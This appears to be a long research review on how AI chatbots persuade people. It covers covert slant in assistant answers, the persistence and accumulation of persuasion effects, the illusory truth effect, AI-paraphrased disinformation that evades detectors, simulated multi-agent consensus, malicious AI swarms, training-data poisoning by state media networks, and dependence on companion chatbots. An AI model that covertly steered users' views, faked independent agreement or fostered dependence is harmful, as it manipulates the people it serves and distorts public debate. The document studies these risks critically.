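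Chatbots may also influence shopping. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. Nobody had told the models to sell anything. The 32% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10 buyers in 100 to 13, or from 50 to 66.

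Kalla's result is therefore a poor guide to influence over decisions about money, health or purchases, where people raise the subject with an assistant themselves and may have no fixed opinion to defend. It is better evidence about politics, and gives good reason to doubt that a hidden slant in everyday answers would quickly shift people's political views as far as an open debate does.

Longer use would give more people a chance to raise a given policy. If the covert effect grew at the same rate for a year, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations, or a little over half the effect of the open conversation. This projection assumes that the effect does not fade and that later arguments work as well as the first. Eight weeks of data with one reported average cannot test either assumption.

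Even the small effect Kalla measured could be valuable to whoever controls a popular assistant. One percentage point is 100 people in every 10,000 users, and that average includes users who never mentioned the policy. An openly persuasive conversation is 21 times as effective, but if only one person in a hundred accepts the offer of one, as in the texting campaigns and the paid Meta advertisements, it changes the minds of about 21 people in every 10,000 offered it. An assistant's owner doesn't need to recruit listeners, so covert influence could change more minds despite its smaller effect. The margin of error matters a great deal, because if the true effect is zero, the assistant would change nobody's mind however many people use it.

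## How long effects last and whether they accumulate

More than half of the effect of a persuasive conversation with an AI disappears within a month, but a small part may last much longer. Researchers measure retention, the share of the effect that remains, by asking participants the original questions again later.

| Study | Outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
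| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, ten issues | Policy views | 1 month | 36% |
| Same study, a much wider set of issues | Policy views | 1 month | 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Candidate preference | About 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | Policy views | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Same study, human persuaders | Policy views | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
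| Same study, AI and canvassers | Donations | About 4.5 months | Not detectable |

The one-month results are fairly similar, although they come from different countries and concern different kinds of opinion. If a third of the shift towards Harris lasted, about 1.3 of the 3.9 points remained a month later.

Lin and colleagues estimated the one-third figure by comparing how far each person had moved just after the conversation with how far the same person was from their starting point a month later. For example, someone who went from 20 to 26 and then back to 22 kept 2 of 6 points. The method assumes that movement caused by the chatbot lasts about as long as movement with other causes. A careless answer just after the conversation also counts as movement but is unlikely to recur a month later, so true retention could be higher than a third. The researchers ran simulations that supported their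 approach.

About 16% of their participants did not return. As a cautious check, the researchers assumed that all of these people had gone back to their original views, which would lower retention from one third to about 28%. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated their 2025 figures only from people who answered both surveys.

A much smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), reports that shifts in moral judgments were still present after 14 to 16 days. Only 47 people completed the follow-up. A sample that small can reliably detect only large effects, so the result adds little to the estimates from the bigger studies.

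### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone from their comparison of AI with expert humans. Of the people who had discussed policy issues, 2,782 (about 69%) rated the same statements again, a median of ten months later. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

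The 95% confidence interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so retention could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, even if the estimate of the immediate effect is exactly right. The human estimate is just as imprecise, and its interval also allows retention of up to about 26%. The data are therefore too imprecise to show that AI's effects fade more slowly than those of human persuaders. They do provide some evidence against the idea that AI's effects fade faster. The researchers had reason to expect faster fading, because people might absorb a rapid stream of AI claims without thinking, and psychologists have found that opinions formed with little thought tend to be less durable.

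The follow-up would overstate how much of the effect lasted if participants who had changed their minds were more likely to return. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human, and AI's lead remained after two statistical corrections for dropouts. These checks support the comparison between AI and humans more directly than they support the 1.9-point figure, which also depends on who returned from the control group.

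The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, meaning they did not publish a plan for it in advance. They did reuse the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments, which left them less freedom to pick a favourable analysis. But the lower end of the interval is close to zero, and any forecast of lasting influence depends heavily on this one result, so the follow-up needs a preregistered replication.

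In the fundraising experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about 4.5 months later and could again donate some of it to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The estimated gap between them was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so AI's lead was probably no more than about a third of the original 14.7 pence.

This does not mean that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on attitudes. If 14% of AI's original effect on donations had lasted, as it did for attitudes, the effect would have shrunk from 21.3 pence to 3 pence. The follow-up would probably have missed an effect that small, since even the original estimate had a margin of error of almost 5 pence either way.

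### A model of repeated conversations

All these studies measured what remained of a conversation when nobody repeated it. A person who talks with a chatbot every month may hear the next argument before the last one has worn off. A simple model of accumulation is:

> A(t) = r × A(t − 1) + b

- A(t) is the person's total shift just after conversation number t.
- b is the effect of each exposure.
- r is the share retained between exposures.

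Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each conversation moves them 10 points, and 40% of the total survives each month. A month after the first conversation, 4 points remain, so the second brings the total to 14. The third brings it to 15.6. The total levels off near 16.7, where the person loses 10 points a month and each new conversation replaces them. In general, the limit is b / (1 − r), where b is the number of points each conversation adds and r is the fraction of the total that survives from one conversation to the next.

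In this model, repeating the conversations maintains an effect but barely enlarges it. That could be enough for an election campaign, which needs the effect only on election day. But if the conversations stop, an effect of 10 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, because only 40% of it remains after each month and 0.4^10 is about 0.0001.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% of the effect remained after a median of ten months. If the effect faded at a constant rate, people would have to keep 82% of it each month to reach that figure, which is about twice the retention measured after one month. The fading therefore probably slows down. An earlier study of newspaper opinion pieces, which Baum and colleagues review, found a similar pattern. About half the effect disappeared over ten days, and the rest remained for up to a month.

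One way to represent this is to split each conversation's 10-point effect into 1.4 points that last and 8.6 that fade. For the total to be 4 points after a month, about 30% of the fading part must remain each month. The lasting parts add up across conversations.

| Number of monthly conversations | Total shift if everything fades at the same rate | Total shift if 14% of each effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
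| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 20.7 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 29.1 |
| 24 | 16.7 | 45.9 |

The two versions are almost identical for the first three months, so researchers could not tell them apart in a short trial. After two years, one total is nearly three times the other.

The right-hand column combines figures from different studies, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. The 40% comes from GPT-4o conversations that researchers followed up after a month, while the 14% comes from newer models, other participants and other issues. The result also depends heavily on the share of the effect that lasts. Twelve conversations would produce a shift of about 19 points if that share is 3%, the low end of the rough range for retention, and about 40 points if it is 26%. The effect left after ten months may still be fading slowly, in which case the total would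 eventually level off too.

The most important assumption is that the twelfth conversation changes a person's view as much as the first. None of the follow-ups tested this, because they measured how much of the effect of past conversations remained and did not give people another conversation on the same issue.

### Experiments with repeated exposure

Baum and colleagues tried to test this assumption with partisan news. In November 2017, they began a three-week experiment on marijuana legalisation with 7,393 Americans. Participants read a supportive article from the liberal channel MSNBC, an opposing one from the conservative channel Fox News, or one about grocery shopping. They read a second article a week later and answered a final survey a week after that. The researchers chose both articles at random for some participants, so they could compare people who read the same side twice with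 people who read about groceries first and politics second.

The experiment found some lasting effect. Among people who were assigned their first article and chose their second, the Fox article moved opinion 0.14 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and the estimate two weeks later was 0.22. The apparent increase is well within the margin of error. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

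In 2021, the team ran two further experiments on whether the government should break up large technology companies. Participants saw partisan material once and answered again about a week later. An MSNBC video raised the number of companies people wanted to break up by 0.49 on average, and the increase was still 0.23 after a week, but the effect of Fox articles was close to zero by then. In one experiment 46% of participants did not return, and in the other about 61% did not, although dropout was not systematically related to what people had seen.

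The test of accumulation was inconclusive. Only 1,194 people had both articles assigned at random, and the design split them across nine combinations, with at most 148 people in each. The confidence interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, so two articles might have moved people strongly in the opposite direction, had no more effect than one, or had almost six times the effect.

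Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people an adequate test would need. If the second Fox article had as large an effect as the first, they would need 33,083 people for the full design and 11,028 for the simplest one. They thought a smaller effect was more likely, and detecting it would require even more people. They concluded that experiments could not realistically measure how partisan media effects accumulate.

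This conclusion doesn't apply to chatbots, because a conversation with an AI has a larger effect than a short article. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Kalla's single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about 2.6 times as much as the Fox article. With an effect of that size, the simplest design would need about 1,600 people if the effects of two conversations added up fully.

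If people kept only 40% of the first effect by the time of the second conversation, two conversations would have 1.4 times the effect of one. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 10,000 people. An experiment that large is possible, since the *Levers* experiments recruited 76,977. Researchers would need to assign people to three groups: two neutral conversations, a neutral conversation followed by a persuasive one, and two persuasive conversations on the same issue.

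Several AI studies have used repeated sessions, but they do not yet show whether effects accumulate. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations in four waves, with persuasion measured after each one. The data could show whether later conversations move people less than earlier ones. But to separate accumulation from fading, researchers also need a comparison group that had only the last conversation, and 770 participants would be too few to detect a modest difference between such groups.

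Another trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), shows that long studies are practical. It recruited 1,400 American adults and asked those in its three AI groups to discuss personal problems with a chatbot 12 times in three weeks, for at least seven turns each time. 84% of them completed all 12 sessions. The trial compared flattering, challenging and neutral chatbots and did not test persuasion on a policy. A similar schedule with a political chatbot could provide much of the missing evidence, though paid participants who finish 12 sessions may be more patient than ordinary users.

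Kalla's eight-week trial came closer to everyday exposure, but its single reported average cannot test the model either.

### Why later conversations may do less

Research on news gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. In one experiment that Baum and colleagues review, a second exposure to like-minded partisan media increased polarisation further, but by less than the first. Another found that repeated exposure might add nothing. This may be because people had already heard the best arguments, either in the study or before it. A chatbot has an advantage over a repeated article because it can bring up new facts each time. But later claims within a conversation seem to add less than earlier ones, and the same could be true of later conversations.

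The total shift would be much smaller if the effect declined even modestly from one conversation to the next. Suppose each conversation has only 70% of the effect of the one before. The lasting parts then shrink from 1.4 points to 0.98, then 0.69 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 4.7. After twelve monthly conversations, the total shift would be about 5 points instead of 29, which is less than the shift right after the first conversation.

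The scale's upper limit also restricts accumulation. Someone who starts at 80 out of 100 can rise only 20 points, and the figures in the right-hand column of the table would pass that limit with the sixth conversation. Ceilings already affect experiments with one conversation. In the American election study by Lin and colleagues, participants rated how likely they were to vote, and more than half of them typically started at or very near 100. Among Harris supporters who began below 100, the pro-Harris chatbot produced ratings 5.2 points higher than the pro-Trump chatbot did. Among those already at 100, the difference was 0.5 points. Nobody in that group could rise, so the difference must come from fewer or smaller falls among those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot.

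A ceiling on a survey scale is partly an artefact of measurement. Someone who already answers 100 might become more willing to donate or argue with friends, but their rating would not change. The limit is real for votes, because a committed supporter can cast only one.

Opposing messages also limit accumulation. If a rival's message pulls the same person back 8 points each month, the net gain per month falls from 10 points to 2. With 40% retention, the total then levels off at 3.3 points instead of 16.7. People often see both sides even when no campaign arranges it. When participants in the marijuana experiment could choose their second article, only about a third chose the same outlet as in the first week, roughly what random choice among three outlets would produce.

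An opponent can also attack the chatbot instead of answering its arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* by warning people about a chatbot's political bias. The stronger of their two warnings lowered people's ratings of how persuasive the chatbot was by 0.31 standard deviations, and their willingness to let an AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20. In the model's terms, such a warning reduces b and may also reduce the number of conversations.

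## Repetition and the sense that a claim is true

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Later conversations may add little in the way of argument, because the person has already heard the best ones, but repetition alone can still make a claim more believable. Campaigns could use AI to exploit this cheaply, because a language model can repeat one claim in thousands of wordings and under thousands of names.

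### A standard experiment

In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), American adults read 50 obscure trivia statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", and rated how interesting they were. A week later, the same people rated the truth of these statements, mixed with 50 new ones, from 1 to 6. The repeated statements averaged 4.49 and the new ones 3.76. Each statement was new to some participants and familiar to others, so the gap cannot come from the statements themselves.

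Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the effect in 1977. Their participants rated plausible statements in three sessions, held two weeks apart according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*. Some statements were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and others were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). Participants rated the repeated statements truer in each session than in the one before, and the ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

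In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies. The effect of repetition on truth ratings was 0.53 standard deviations when they compared repeated statements with new ones, and 0.39 when they compared people's earlier and later ratings of the same statement. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37, after correcting for small studies that report unusually large effects. The correction matters because an earlier review found significant results in 96% of studies, which suggests that many null results went unpublished. On Hassan and Barber's six-point scale, 0.37 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a point, so the gap of 0.73 they found was unusually large.

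### Why repetition feels like evidence

The most common explanation is processing fluency, or how easy a statement is to take in. A sentence takes less effort to read the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often a sensible habit, since people tend to meet true claims more often than false ones. Even without repetition, people give higher truth ratings to statements in an easy-to-read font or in speech that is easy to understand. Researchers have reversed the effect by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood.

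People also tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most studies measure only truth ratings, so their results don't show whether repetition makes a statement seem truer in particular or better in general.

Memory of a trustworthy source cannot fully explain the effect, because it appears even when researchers tell participants that the source is unreliable. Memory of the source still seems to matter, though. In 16 estimates that Ye and colleagues pooled, participants who learned during the first exposure that a source was unreliable later rated its statements 0.73 standard deviations *less* true than new ones. These mixed results make sense if repetition makes a claim feel true and a remembered reason for doubt can override that feeling.

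### Why the first repetitions add most

Hassan and Barber varied how often people saw each statement in the first session, up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 in the other.

| Times shown | Truth rating, first experiment | Truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
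| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first showing added 0.62 points and the next 26 together added 0.61. Fluency would explain this pattern, because a claim is noticeably easier to read the second time, but each later repetition adds less ease until the gain is barely noticeable.

Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic:

> truth rating = a + b × log(n + 1)

Here n is the number of showings, a is the rating of a new statement and b sets how steep the curve is. Every doubling of n + 1 raises the rating by the same amount, so going from 0 showings to 1 adds as much as going from 1 to 3 or from 3 to 7. This curve fit participants' ratings better than a straight line did, with an average correlation of 0.56 against 0.47 in the second experiment. But the ratings level off faster than the formula implies. If every doubling added 0.62 points, 27 showings would bring the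 rating to 6.6, above the top of the scale. The researchers found no significant gain beyond nine showings.

On these figures, showing a claim once to each of 27 people would therefore gain a campaign about 16.7 points in total, while showing it 27 times to one person would gain about 1.2. Cheap repetition helps a campaign most when it reaches new people, and AI does little to find them.

The curve might be less flat in everyday life. Only 51 and 57 people remained in the two analyses, and they saw all the repetitions in one sitting of about an hour. Preliminary results from the same laboratory suggest that repetitions work better when they are spread out.

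### Knowledge, plausibility and delay

Knowing the right answer does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition. Hassan and Barber cite a 2015 study by Fazio and colleagues in which repetition raised the truth ratings of statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, the effect extends to claims that conflict with people's views on climate science.

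Pennycook and colleagues (2018) tested false headlines from the 2016 US presidential election. Seeing a headline just once before made people rate it as more accurate, even when it carried a fact-checking warning or went against their politics. Across the studies Ye and colleagues pooled, however, the effect was only 0.17 standard deviations for headlines, compared with 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia. People may be more careful with anything that looks like news on social media. Researchers also often choose trivia that nobody is sure about, so repetition can change the ratings more.

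The evidence on whether repetition makes absurd claims seem truer is mixed. Some studies found no reliable effect, but another found that repetition raised truth ratings even for "The earth is a perfect square". A rating scale may miss small changes, because someone who goes from certain to nearly certain that a claim is false may give the lowest rating both times.

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week or a month after they first saw the statements. Across all the delays, repeated statements had an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The effect shrank as the delay grew but was still present after a month. Ye and colleagues found no steady decline across studies, but those studies differed in many ways besides the delay. Henderson and colleagues' result is better evidence because they set out to vary only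 the delay.

### What weakens the effect

Repetition does less to make a statement seem true when people are asked to judge its truth the first time they see it. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect of repetition was 0.10 standard deviations when people made this judgment, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they simply read or listened. People who check a claim may recall relevant facts and then rely less on how easy it is to read. But the protection seems to fade after about two days, so people probably need frequent prompts to think about accuracy.

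General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. But when participants had some sign during the first phase that a particular statement was false, repetition lowered its truth rating by 0.18 standard deviations on average. Telling them afterwards which statements had been false produced the largest reversal, although that result rests on only seven estimates.

Repeating a claim may do more to make it seem true in a social media feed than in an argument with a chatbot. Judging whether a claim is true weakens the effect of repetition, and a chatbot user who asks "Is this true?" is already making that judgement, unlike someone who scrolls past the claim while looking for something else.

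### From a truer claim to a changed vote

Most of these experiments end by asking people to rate how true a claim is. To have political influence, the claim must also affect their attitudes, and those attitudes must affect what they do. A voter may come to believe that a bridge went over budget and still support the mayor who built it.

The effect could shrink considerably between belief and attitude. Suppose that raising belief by one standard deviation moved a political attitude by 0.3. A headline effect of 0.17 would then move the attitude by about 0.05, a seventh of the effect of Kalla's open conversation. The 0.3 is invented, and a claim that decides an issue for someone could have a much larger effect, but a truth rating cannot be used as a measure of attitude.

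Hassan and Barber suggest that repetition on television may have led to deaths. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Fox News host Sean Hannity played down the virus while his colleague Tucker Carlson warned about it. A one-standard-deviation increase in viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with 34% more deaths on a date in April 2020. But the two hosts gave different messages, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of repeating a message from the effect of its content.

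Research on advertising gives more direct evidence about voting. Chu (2025), in *The persuasiveness of political targeting*, used browser tracking to count the Facebook advertisements people saw in the two and a half months before the 2021 Dutch election. People who saw more advertisements for a party were slightly more likely to vote for it. Chu also surveyed the same people repeatedly, which strengthens the evidence, but nobody randomised who saw the advertisements, and parties may have targeted voters who were already starting to favour them.

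*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* cites a 2023 study by Vellani and colleagues in which people were more willing to share statements they had seen before, apparently because the statements seemed more accurate. If this holds on real platforms, repetition could widen a claim's audience as well as make it more believable.

### When repetition tires people

Repeated messages can also put people off. Harvard Chan School's *Lessons learned* describes a 2023 study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. With repetition, people who distrusted scientific authority found the messages harder to understand and more exhausting, and became less likely to support measures against climate change. People who trusted scientific authority found them easier and became more supportive. A campaign that repeats the same message to everyone could therefore put off the people it most needs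 to persuade.

Repetition can also reveal an attempt to persuade. Koch and Zerback, whose study Hassan and Barber review, put the claim that microcredits reduced poverty into a newspaper interview one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect that he was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief in the claim. Trivia statements give readers no reason for suspicion, so experiments that use them probably overstate how much repetition helps an obvious campaign.

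The point at which repetition backfires depends on the outcome measured and the timing. In one meta-analysis, attitudes towards advertisements improved for up to about ten exposures and then worsened. Another found that liking for neutral things rose until about 62 exposures. In an experiment by Chu, people's ratings of political advertisements fell from day to day at first and later recovered, perhaps because the advertisements were spaced further apart than in most laboratory studies.

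### Paraphrase by AI

If identical messages look like a campaign, an operator could have AI reword them. Dash, Xu and colleagues (*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, 2025) tested such rewording on posts from two disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US election was stolen and the other that elites were using COVID-19 for profit and power. GPT-3.5 rewrote the posts with 44% more varied vocabulary and nearly the same meaning. The researchers showed 1,200 people identical copies, paraphrases or unrelated posts.

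Neither version clearly increased belief. Paraphrases raised the rating of the exact false claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, but the confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.29. Most participants rejected the claims from the start, which may have limited the effect of repetition. In an unplanned analysis, paraphrases raised belief more among Republicans than among Democrats.

Paraphrases raised people's estimates of how widely others accepted the campaign's story by 1.7 on the researchers' measure. Identical copies raised them by 1.2, which was not significant. The difference between the two was not significant either, so this is weak evidence that paraphrasing helps. Identical copies made people less willing to share the posts, while paraphrases had no clear effect on sharing.

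In the pooled studies, Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between repeating a statement's exact words and repeating only its meaning, so there is no firm reason to expect paraphrase to make a claim seem truer than exact repetition does. Paraphrase may help an operator more by avoiding detection, since the detectors that Dash and colleagues tried failed to recognise the AI-written posts. A newer model could probably write more natural posts than GPT-3.5, but they would still repeat the same claim.

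### Simulated agreement

AI can also make one speaker look like many. Agreement is good evidence when people reach their opinions independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person who judges it is right 60% of the time. If five independent people call it true, the odds that it is true are 1.5⁵ to 1, a probability of about 88%. If one operator runs five accounts that all call it true, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and the probability is 60%. A reader who mistakes the accounts for five independent people will be far too confident in the claim.

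Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, presented 93 people with the same arguments from one, three or five chatbots. When the chatbots disagreed with the participants, people who heard from three moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' side on a six-point scale, while people who heard from one moved 0.16 points away. Five chatbots were not significantly more persuasive than one, perhaps because people resisted the pressure. Six participants in the five-chatbot group reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with one in the single-chatbot group. People did not find the larger groups more informative, which suggests that they felt outnumbered rather than better informed.

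With about 30 people per group, these results are fragile. Three chatbots had more influence than one on the question of whether violent video games promote violence, but not on self-driving cars. Five chatbots did not have more influence than one, which could be due to chance as easily as to resistance.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in group chats with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their ratings fastest and most when all three agents opposed them throughout. But this measure counts movement in either direction, including away from the agents' position. When the analysis took direction into account, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). Changes on questions of value were smaller and less consistent. Some participants thought the agreement sounded scripted and held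 more firmly to their own view. The experiment had no group with a single agent, so it cannot show what the additional agents contributed.

Participants in Song and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking with AI, so they had good reason to suspect the voices shared one source. Fake accounts that pose as separate humans might persuade people more. A better test would present the same claims as coming from either one person or several unconnected people, and measure attitudes again weeks later.

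### Swarms of AI accounts

The most serious forecasts concern large groups of such accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal with varied content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect swarms to plant the same story in different communities and like one another's posts until the story seems to have majority support. They say these harms depend on how platforms, media and governments respond.

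Earlier influence campaigns give little evidence that such effects are already large. The Russian accounts active on Twitter around the 2016 US election had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation, and that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed they faced. This is a reasonable argument about what operators could do, but it doesn't show that readers would respond differently.

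Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of automation:

- **AI-assisted content:** people use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
- **Coordinated personas:** many accounts keep distinct identities, but people direct most of what they do.
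- **Adaptive campaigns:** AI agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less human supervision.
- **Goal-revising swarms:** agents also change their intermediate goals and divide up the work among themselves.

The use of AI to write propaganda is well documented. One state-backed campaign published more articles around the time it began using AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Small models on ordinary computers can also write short political messages in the voice of an invented person, but nobody has tested them in a coordinated real-world campaign. Swarms of AI agents that revise their own goals remain speculative.

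Operators may also repeat claims to get them into language models' training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visited, apparently for this purpose. In a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, additional training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models' answers more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. A chatbot could therefore repeat a planted claim to people who never saw the original websites, but the study does not show how often that happens or whether it changes anyone's mind.

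Schroeder and colleagues (2026) expect operations that combine people and AI to appear before autonomous ones. AI would supply volume and variety, and people would supply local knowledge, established accounts and credibility.

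## Companion chatbots and long relationships

Operators of a swarm want their accounts to look like many strangers who agree. A companion chatbot, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship, is a single speaker, but its user may know and trust it. Barnes and other early writers feared this kind of influence most. By contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans, a typical conversation was six turns between strangers.

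People can form such a relationship without a dedicated companion app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of those users had turned to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

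### How a companion differs from a stranger

Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, imagines a companion chatbot that has a record of a user's bad nights and of her partner's recent return to work. It mentions a new sleep medication, says her insurance would cover all but $15, and offers her an appointment in a free hour the next afternoon. This invented example combines several possible causes of influence, which researchers would have to test one at a time.

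- A companion remembers what the user has disclosed. Researchers can switch memory on for some users and off for others.
- It can pick its moment. Researchers can have it make the same suggestion at a random time or just after the user mentions a related worry.
- It can offer or withhold approval. Researchers can have it praise everyone equally, or praise only people who move towards its position.
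- The user seeks it out. Researchers can ask everyone to choose a persona, then give half of them their choice and the rest a different persona that makes the same arguments.

All four might work through trust. But people may also trust a chatbot because they already agree with it, so a correlation between trust and persuasion is only weak evidence for this.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

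Kirk and colleagues ran one of the largest trials of these relationships. They made five versions of the same chatbot using a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that researchers can turn up or down. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experiences. The 2,028 participants each talked with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional subjects or British policy debates, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

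The table compares people who had the warmer, relationship-seeking versions with people who had the colder ones.

| Outcome | Difference, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
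| Belief that AI really is conscious | 4.9 |
| Reliance, including acting on its advice | 2.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | 0.2, not significant |

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. People found the warm versions more engaging, but that lead fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, not the warmest.

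Most of these outcomes describe feelings about the chatbot. Someone can miss a chatbot and still ignore its opinion on rent control. Reliance is the outcome closest to influence, and warmth raised it only slightly. Talking about emotional subjects instead of policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as warmth did.

The belief in AI consciousness is an exception because it concerns the world outside the relationship. Warmth also seemed to affect this belief only after repeated contact. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later, and warmth made no detectable difference to their belief. The belief may build up over many sessions, or the effect of a single session may have faded by then. The warm versions talked as if they had feelings, which people may have taken as evidence of consciousness, so the result doesn't establish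 that they believed the chatbot because they trusted it. Hearing such talk every day might have had the same effect even from a chatbot they had no relationship with.

### Heavy users and self-selection

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (by text, with a neutral ChatGPT voice or with a more expressive one) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not political opinions.

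People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with others. But the researchers randomised only the voice and the topic. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 minute to almost 28. The link with loneliness may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes part of this problem. The adjustment doesn't account for events during the month, such as a marriage breaking down, that make someone lonelier and lead them to talk to the chatbot more.

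Self-selection also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Among people with the same daily use, those with a voice chatbot were slightly less dependent than those who typed. However, the expressive voice made people spend longer with the chatbot, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Comparing people at six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with about average users of the expressive voice.

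Loneliness decreased slightly across the whole trial, but every participant had a chatbot, so the decrease could be due to the season as easily as to the chatbot.

Self-selection would be even more misleading in a study of persuasion. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion chatbot that praises free buses, and half of them already support free buses while the other half oppose them. After a year, 80% of the supporters but only 40% of the opponents are still using it, which leaves 400 supporters and 200 opponents. Two thirds of the long-term users now share the chatbot's view, although it has changed nobody's mind. A researcher who surveyed only these users could easily mistake this for influence.

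### Memory, warmth and trust as causes

Giving chatbots memory of their users has had little effect in trials so far. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and became more willing to take its advice, but memory did not speed up either change.

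After the last session, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants thought that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible uses. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. They accepted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion, but this result was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for multiple tests.

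The growing closeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone had five sessions and there was no comparison group without them. Akbulut and colleagues also analysed only people who finished, and some of the roughly 10% who dropped out may have been those who liked the chatbot least.

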